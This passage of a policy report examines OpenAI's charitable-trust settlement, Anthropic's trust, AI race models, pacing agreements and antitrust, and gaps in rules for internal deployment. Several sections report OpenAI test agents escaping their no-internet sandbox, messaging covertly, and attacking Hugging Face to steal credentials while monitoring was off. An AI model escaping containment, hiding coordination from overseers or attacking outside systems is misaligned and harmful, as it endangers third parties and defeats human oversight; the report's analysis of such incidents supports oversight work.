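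Under California law, a charity's directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and the attorney general enforces this duty, as the *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* explains. Attorney General Rob Bonta also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Shareholders can sue a company that misuses their money, but the beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission need someone to act for them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

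Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. After she and Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Both officials then negotiated further terms and in late October 2025 agreed not to object. The outcome resembled a merger settlement because neither official had to prove that OpenAI had broken the law. But they were protecting a charity's purpose rather than competition, so they could ask for safety terms that no antitrust judge could have ordered.

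### Ownership and control

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

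New investment therefore dilutes the foundation's wealth but not its control. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%,

as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the conversion, calculates. The foundation could still appoint every director.

The table sorts the main terms, most of which come from the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

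| Term | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Structural | It determines who decides, through shares the foundation owns |
| The foundation must approve a sale of the company, a change of mission and most new shares that could vote on directors | Structural | It stops the company from bypassing the foundation's control |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release | Mixed | It moves some decisions to another body, but by contract and only on safety |
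| At least two foundation directors stay off the company's board | Mixed | It changes who oversees the company, but leaves ownership alone |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Conduct | It limits how the same directors decide |
| The company gives the foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs | Conduct | It is a form of compulsory access |
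| The foundation gives California 21 days' notice of certain changes | Conduct | It gives officials time to act but no veto |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Conduct | It requires disclosure |

The right to appoint directors is structural even though the foundation already controlled the old subsidiary. The attorneys general got OpenAI to drop its first plan and so prevented a change of control, much as an agency does when it blocks a merger.

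The safety committee is harder to classify because it belongs to the foundation, which has no shareholders. If it belonged to the company's own board, its veto would be a conduct rule, since the people running the company could replace its members.

The foundation's control has two gaps. Its board can decide to give up the Class N shares. And although the agreements give the foundation the *sole* power to appoint directors, they don't call its power to remove them "sole", so someone else may be able to remove them too.

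### What the safety terms require

The Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract also gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be a member.

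These powers are stronger than those of an outside verifier under the FRONTIER Act, whose recommendations a developer might be able to ignore. But the foundation's board granted these powers in a 2024 resolution, and the California agreement requires only advance notice before the board materially changes them.

The rule about profit is unusually strict. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. If delaying a model would make it safer but cost shareholders $2 billion, directors of other public benefit corporations could weigh that loss, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to.

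It is difficult to tell whether directors obey this rule. A director could argue that an early release serves the mission because it pays for safety research, and outsiders could not tell whether this was the real reason. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has also not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The company could therefore follow the rule but apply it to very few decisions.

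California receives 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice period starts only when Bonta's office has all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the foundation's expense. If the office objects, it has to persuade the foundation or go to court. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

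### How the foundation has used its powers

The committee has delayed releases. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said he had met no resistance. This is good evidence that the power works, although it comes from the committee's own chair. The public does not know how long the delays lasted or what risks prompted them.

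A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI lost control of models it was still evaluating. According to Not For Private Gain, agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, stealing credentials and copying private code.

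A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because the models had not been released. The committee's oversight also covers development, so it might have had the authority to stop the tests from resuming on 7 July. But it could have used that authority only if somebody had brought the decision to it, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anybody did. The company later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

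On 9 September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board and the committee. He became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices.

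Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the foundation and the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and obstructed the investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

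The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta could also use against a developer that has no affiliated charity. Suing the foundation is awkward because any penalty it pays would come from the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

### Whether the foundation really controls the company

The agreements gave the foundation power over the company, but the two boards share most of their members. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements. If the foundation's board decides by simple majority, the two directors who sit only on that board would need the votes of four of the other nine to overrule the company.

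Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who run banks that are OpenAI customers. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself judges whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

The foundation also has a financial reason to want the company to grow. At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delayed release lowered the value of those holdings by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, roughly 40 times its 2025 grants. Its directors have a legal duty to put the mission first, but unlike the independent buyer in a divestiture, the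 foundation gains along with the other investors when OpenAI's shares rise.

Staffing is another weakness. The committee consists of part-time directors, and by September 2026 there was no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the foundation's committee the final decision on releases.

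The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further in October 2025, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, it had never imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, although it could not keep him out. The two formal delays have weakened the criticism further.

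OpenAI has answered some of its critics. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, before the agreements, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached a charitable trust and said a full account of the facts would show it was complying with the law. In April 2026 it asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk, whom it accused of trying to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Neither letter resolves the problem of the overlapping boards, and OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence.

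In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the terms. It found that OpenAI had met five, including the foundation's right to appoint directors, and presumed that it had met another eight. It listed three as possible breaches, including the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Outsiders can check who holds the Class N shares, but they would need to see private deliberations to judge how directors weighed a risk. Antitrust agencies have the same difficulty with conduct remedies.

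In May 2026 Economic Security California, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The terms already offer some protection, because the company needs the foundation's approval to create most kinds of shares that could vote on directors. But the foundation could give that approval, and Bonta could not replace the agreement with a stricter one unless both sides consented.

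### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also gives an outside body, a trust, power over its board, but the company designed the arrangement itself. Anthropic completed its share offering on 20 November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, describes how the trust works alongside the new shareholders.

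The trust generally elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors through a special class of shares that pay nothing. Anthropic intends its trustees to be experts with no financial interest in the company. Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven founders, can outvote everyone else on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees receive a separate class of shares with voting rights on a few matters.

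Those employee votes may be important, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also concludes that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
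|---|---|---|
| Directors it appoints | All | A majority |
| Financial stake in the company | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 | None |
| How it can stop a release | Directly, through its safety committee | Through the directors it elects |
| What directors weigh on safety | Only the mission | Shareholders' finances, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can check or overrule it | The two attorneys general can take it to court | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

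The trust guards better against conflicts of interest, but the foundation has stronger formal powers. A trustee who favours a delay gives up no investment gains and, unlike most of the foundation's directors, should not also be responsible for the company's profits. But the directors the trust elects must consider shareholders' financial interests, even when making decisions about safety.

A majority of board seats is also not always a majority of sitting directors. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous account written before the offering, explains that the trust could then fill four of seven seats but had left one vacant. This split the board three to three, and the chief executive could break a tie. The October filing promises the trust a majority of the *authorised* seats, so a vacancy could have a similar effect. The account also notes that the trustees choose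 their own successors and that the trust agreement is not public.

### What control of one developer can reach

A controlling body that uses its powers can go further than most safety laws. It can replace a chief executive who ignores warnings, pay for more testing or stop a project before any model exists. It can act even if no model has crossed a computing threshold and no risk meets a legal definition of catastrophe. For example, the foundation could appoint directors who refuse to allow election manipulation, which often falls outside the FRONTIER Act.

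The foundation has authority only over OpenAI, so it cannot direct how Microsoft uses the technology Microsoft has licensed, or stop researchers from taking their skills to another developer. The California agreement applies only to its parties, and both states had power over OpenAI's ownership because a charity controlled the company. No charity controls Google or Meta, so an attorney general could not demand the same terms from them.

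Suppose OpenAI's committee holds back a dangerous model for six months and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one after two. The public gets two months of protection, and OpenAI may lose customers for the other four. The delay might still be worthwhile, since OpenAI would not add to the harm and could use the time to improve its safeguards. But competition makes each delay more expensive, and the foundation has no power over the decisions of OpenAI's competitors.

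One commitment does concern rivals. OpenAI promised Delaware that it would follow the principles of its charter, which includes a pledge to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This would leave one fewer developer competing. However, OpenAI has said little publicly about how it would carry out the pledge, and the other project would have no duty to accept its help or slow down.

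## Racing, pacing agreements and the number of developers

If every developer fears that a delay will let a less careful competitor get ahead, they may all take fewer precautions than they would like. In a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. A government could require the same precautions of every developer or let developers agree to slow down. It could also use structural tools to try to change the number of developers.

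### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = *c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference because their AI never gets built.

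A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of μ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions can make up the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a sixth of it if μ is 6.

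Suppose there are five teams, μ is 1, *e* is 0.5, and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice, each sets its safety at

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*) = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 5) = 0.4,

so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth *s* × *e* = 0.2 more than losing, so the team gains 0.002. But it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.002. The gain and the loss cancel out.

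With two teams, the same formula gives complete safety and no risk. Each team now has a one-in-two chance of winning, so it is much more likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The teams' knowledge also matters. With *e* still at 0.5, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
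|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8, and at the maximum enmity the threshold is about 7.3.

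This exception probably doesn't describe the industry today. Developers can test each other's released models, so they know roughly how their capabilities compare, although unreleased models are harder to judge. In the theoretical model, extra teams always add risk when every team's capability is known.

The percentages mean little, because nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies. The model also has one race with one winner, whereas developers release a series of models and can learn from small accidents. And it leaves out customers and employees who prefer a careful company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that such people can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more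 interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but he also accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is very real.

### What a uniform testing mandate changes

Suppose the law requires all five teams to raise their safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The rule lowers every score by the same amount, so no team loses its place. A developer might therefore support a rule for everyone that it would not adopt alone.

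However, teams still have an incentive to be first. At a safety level of 0.8, a team that secretly cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.004 from its better chance of winning and loses 0.002 from the extra risk, so every team would like to break the rule and none has a reason to do more than it requires. The temptation is greater than before the law, because a win is worth more when the winner's AI is likely to work.

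In practice, a mandate also covers only the precautions its drafters thought to include. A developer could run every required test and still save time by cutting research into why its model behaves as it does. A testing mandate can make a race much safer, but this depends on good tests and good enforcement for as long as the race lasts.

### The call to pace the frontier

The 2026 proposals go beyond testing and aim to limit the speed of AI development. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The July letter asked the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level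 of capability.

Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

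His plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, and he asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations.

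Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

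Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that freezes every developer's position benefits the leader, but a cap on the most advanced models could hurt it, because competitors below the cap could keep improving until they caught up. Whether a limit would benefit Anthropic therefore depends on its design, and there is still no agreement on that. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice or how anyone would enforce it.

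Amodei's November essay shifts from a private agreement towards legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control of the overall pace. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If that is right, even the leading company cannot do much by slowing down alone.

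### Why an agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal *per se* because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

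Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could mean years of litigation and triple damages.

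The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a high risk if they sign a formal agreement. In a middle option, each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

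To make a pause work, developers need clear commitments, a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. Those provisions would also be a prosecutor's best evidence that the developers had made an unlawful agreement.

Less ambitious cooperation is much safer legally. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms, including shared incident reports, common technical standards and joint testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. None of this requires companies to limit or delay releases, although exchanging information about unreleased products could create a separate antitrust problem.

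### Conduct that resembles a merger

A pacing agreement suppresses rivalry, as a merger between competitors does, but it changes only the companies' conduct. Each company keeps its own shareholders, computers and staff, so each would still profit by secretly breaking the agreement and speeding up. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged instead, one board would decide when to release a model, and neither half would profit by overtaking the other.

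A pacing agreement therefore has the main weakness of a conduct remedy, and without government backing it lacks the legally empowered monitor and the fines that usually support one. A court will also not enforce the agreement if it breaks antitrust law. However, the companies can end the agreement and resume competing when the danger passes, which would be very hard after a merger.

Antitrust law is nevertheless harsher on a pacing agreement than on a merger. Agencies and courts assess the likely effects of each merger, and the merging companies can argue that sharing staff and computing power will help customers. Competitors who merely agree to produce less can't claim those benefits.

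Congress could remove the legal problem by mandating the slowdown. Felstead points out that companies obeying the same binding law are not conspiring with one another. The slowdown would then be a conduct rule backed by inspectors and penalties, which would also protect it better against cheating.

### The lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs ask for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

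*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that *Buist v. Anthropic* draws on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption.

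The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. An executive who praises a proposal has not necessarily promised to follow it, and the replies reported so far contain no dates or limits. The confirmation that three of the companies had been working together for weeks helps the plaintiffs more, but that work may have concerned tests and standards. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers suffered a loss.

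The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accepted the argument about Amodei's request, companies would have a reason not to ask whether a safety plan was lawful. This would also be bad for regulators, who would rather hear about such plans early.

The lawsuit was filed less than three months ago, so the court has had little time to consider any of this. The suit may already have made the companies' lawyers more cautious.

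### The dispute over an exemption

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for developers sharing information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). For example, a developer that discovered how criminals were getting around its safeguards could warn the others. An exemption of this kind would not cover an agreement about how fast to develop models. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. Congress had not enacted an exemption by the time of the lawsuit, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

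The Trump administration has been hostile as well. Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He later signed the voluntary White House accord on safety teams and auditors, which Amodei welcomed as similar to his own first step. But the administration dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

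A developer could want both without contradiction, since one that sincerely feared a race might ask for any measure that would slow everyone. Ferguson's suspicion is still reasonable, because the companies would profit from an exemption that let them discuss product plans, whatever their motives for requesting it.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request a ruse. In their October 2026 article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they instead propose a structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington has better leadership. Neither Congress nor the agencies have to act on the proposal.

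Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption. Several suggested that the agencies issue guidance or answer companies' questions about particular plans. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. Another objected to any attempt to weigh safety against competition, arguing that antitrust officials lack both the authority and the expertise. That is a reason against a waiver run by the FTC, but it may also be a reason for a different agency to set the limits.

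In 2024 the FTC and the DOJ dropped their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry about new ones, so guidance could come fairly soon. In March, Lawfare published a proposal that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves developers more room than the debate suggests.

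This would probably be enough for joint tests and warnings about threats, but it would not be enough for a binding slowdown, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue even if the federal agencies promised not to.

### Fewer developers or more

The structural routes avoid the need for competitors to keep an agreement, but they pull in opposite directions.

| Route | Effect on the number of developers | Main difficulty |
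|---|---|---|
| Merger of two leading developers | One fewer | Antitrust agencies would probably oppose it |
| Joint public project | One in the country, if private work stops | The government must absorb or close every private developer |
| OpenAI's charter promise | One fewer | OpenAI decides when to act on it |
| Blocking a merger | No change | The same companies go on racing |
| Breakup | At least one more | The new companies know each other's work |

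Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging mergers would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about becoming its chief executive or merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined.

In the race model, a merger's effect on safety depends on which teams merge. When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.3, and *e* is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so its safety is 0.4. If the top two merge and stay at 5.0, the lead grows to 0.7 and the merged team's safety rises to 1. But if the second and third merge and reach 4.95, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's safety drops to 0.1. A merger that creates a stronger challenger can therefore make the race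 more dangerous, even though it removes a competitor.

Competition law would usually favour the opposite result. An agency would worry more about a merger between the two leaders than about one that helped smaller companies catch up. It would have no obvious way to count a longer lead as a benefit.

A joint public project would go further, because the government could remove shareholders' pressure for an early release. But the government would also have to stop private developers, or the project would only add another team to the race. Other countries might see the project as a threat and speed up their own work, which would raise enmity in the remaining race. Officials also have deadlines, and a project meant to beat a foreign rival could cut corners even without a profit motive.

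OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success and help it instead. In the race model, this promise is almost ideal because the second team drops out just when it would put the most pressure on the leader. Keeping the promise would be much harder than making it, since OpenAI would have to admit that a competitor was ahead and judge that competitor safe, when its investors might have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI could lawfully stop by itself, but helping a competitor would require an agreement. If the two companies arranged in advance which would withdraw, they could face the same legal problem that a joint pause would raise.

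Breakups and blocked mergers keep more companies in the race. A breakup looks especially bad in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If a court split the leader into two equal halves, neither would have a lead over the other, and if every team knew the others' capabilities, the winner would take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues noted that division would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams forgot what they knew about each other, which former coworkers could hardly do.

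However, the model covers only one kind of danger. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek (2023) see safety risks in both competition and concentration. Competitors may rush unsafe models to market. But if one developer supplies almost everyone, a single fault can reach all its users, and they have no alternative if it neglects quality. With fewer developers, there would also be fewer independent teams to find each other's mistakes, and the people running each developer would have more power. Vipra and Korinek would therefore keep the market open to challengers and have regulators set standards for the most capable models.

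### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network would cost a great deal and carry no extra water. Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable AI models tended toward natural monopoly, since a developer pays an enormous fixed cost for training and can then serve additional users for much less.

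The strength of the tendency depends on how training costs compare with the cost of running the models. Suppose it costs $10 billion to train a model and $5 billion a year to serve the whole market. In the first year, one company spends $15 billion, while two companies with equally good models spend $25 billion between them. If serving the market costs $200 billion a year instead, one company spends $210 billion and two spend $220 billion. The second developer then adds less than 5 per cent to the total cost, which is a small expense if competition improves the product or lowers its price.

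The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly. The industry's record so far supports them. A natural monopoly should have become harder to enter as models grew more expensive, but xAI and DeepSeek both entered late.

That record may be a poor guide if AI now speeds up AI research, as Amodei says it has since the summer. A developer with a slightly better model could use it to build the next one sooner, and a two-month lead might grow to a year. Competitors could still narrow the lead by copying its methods, hiring its staff or learning from its published models, and nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger.

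Whether AI is a natural monopoly matters for anyone who wants to use consolidation as a safety tool. If it is, the number of developers will fall without intervention, and a breakup would be expensive and perhaps temporary. A regulated monopoly would then be a more realistic aim. If Goldstein and Salib are right, a merger of the leading developers would not keep the number down for long, because new companies would enter the market. A government that wanted only one or two developers would then have to keep others out, through licences or control over advanced chips, for as long as it thought the danger lasted.

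## Risks that remain when every developer passes its tests

A testing mandate normally requires testing one model at a time, before release. Even if every model met the standard, a model could cause damage before its release, and products built on different models could fail together. A few people could also use an obedient model to gain power, and the officials who set the standard could come to depend on the companies they supervise.

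### Harm inside the developer

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that the company never meant to release, so a test required before release would not have applied to it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test without internet access. They found a way online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and spent several days attacking Hugging Face in search of answers. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grading would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

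OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with the server crash in July, before the tests resumed, did not know how serious this was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack.

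A conduct rule could address each of these failures by requiring monitoring of all internal tests of capable models and forbidding a restart until someone had explained earlier warnings. OpenAI has adopted some of this itself. After the most severe alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked the state in August to require monitoring during training and testing.

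Existing law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably fell outside the definition, and The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that it did. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that his bill would have covered the attack.

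US federal law does not require developers to report internal models or incidents, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal use, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that most could be read to count internal use as "deployment", but a developer could dispute that reading in court.

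*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies two other problems that clearer wording would not fix. Developers can change internal systems continually, so a test result soon goes out of date. Regulators also get few outside signals of what those systems can do. Regular reports, like the summaries of internal risk in the FRONTIER Act, suit such systems better than a single test before release.

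Changing who owned OpenAI would not have turned on its monitoring. The most relevant structural remedy would be to move the riskiest tests to an independent organisation, which would lose less from a long pause. That organisation would need engineers able to contain the models, and its copy of each model would give thieves another target. Breaking up OpenAI would probably help less, because each successor could run secret tests and would have to pay for its own monitoring. Rules on internal use could therefore have been enough in this case, if inspectors could check whether OpenAI followed them.

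### The same mistake in many products

Testing two models separately does not show whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses two companies' models to check each prescription, and each model misses 5 per cent of dangerous errors. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous error in 400 gets past both. If they always miss the same errors, the second model adds no protection, and one in 20 gets through.

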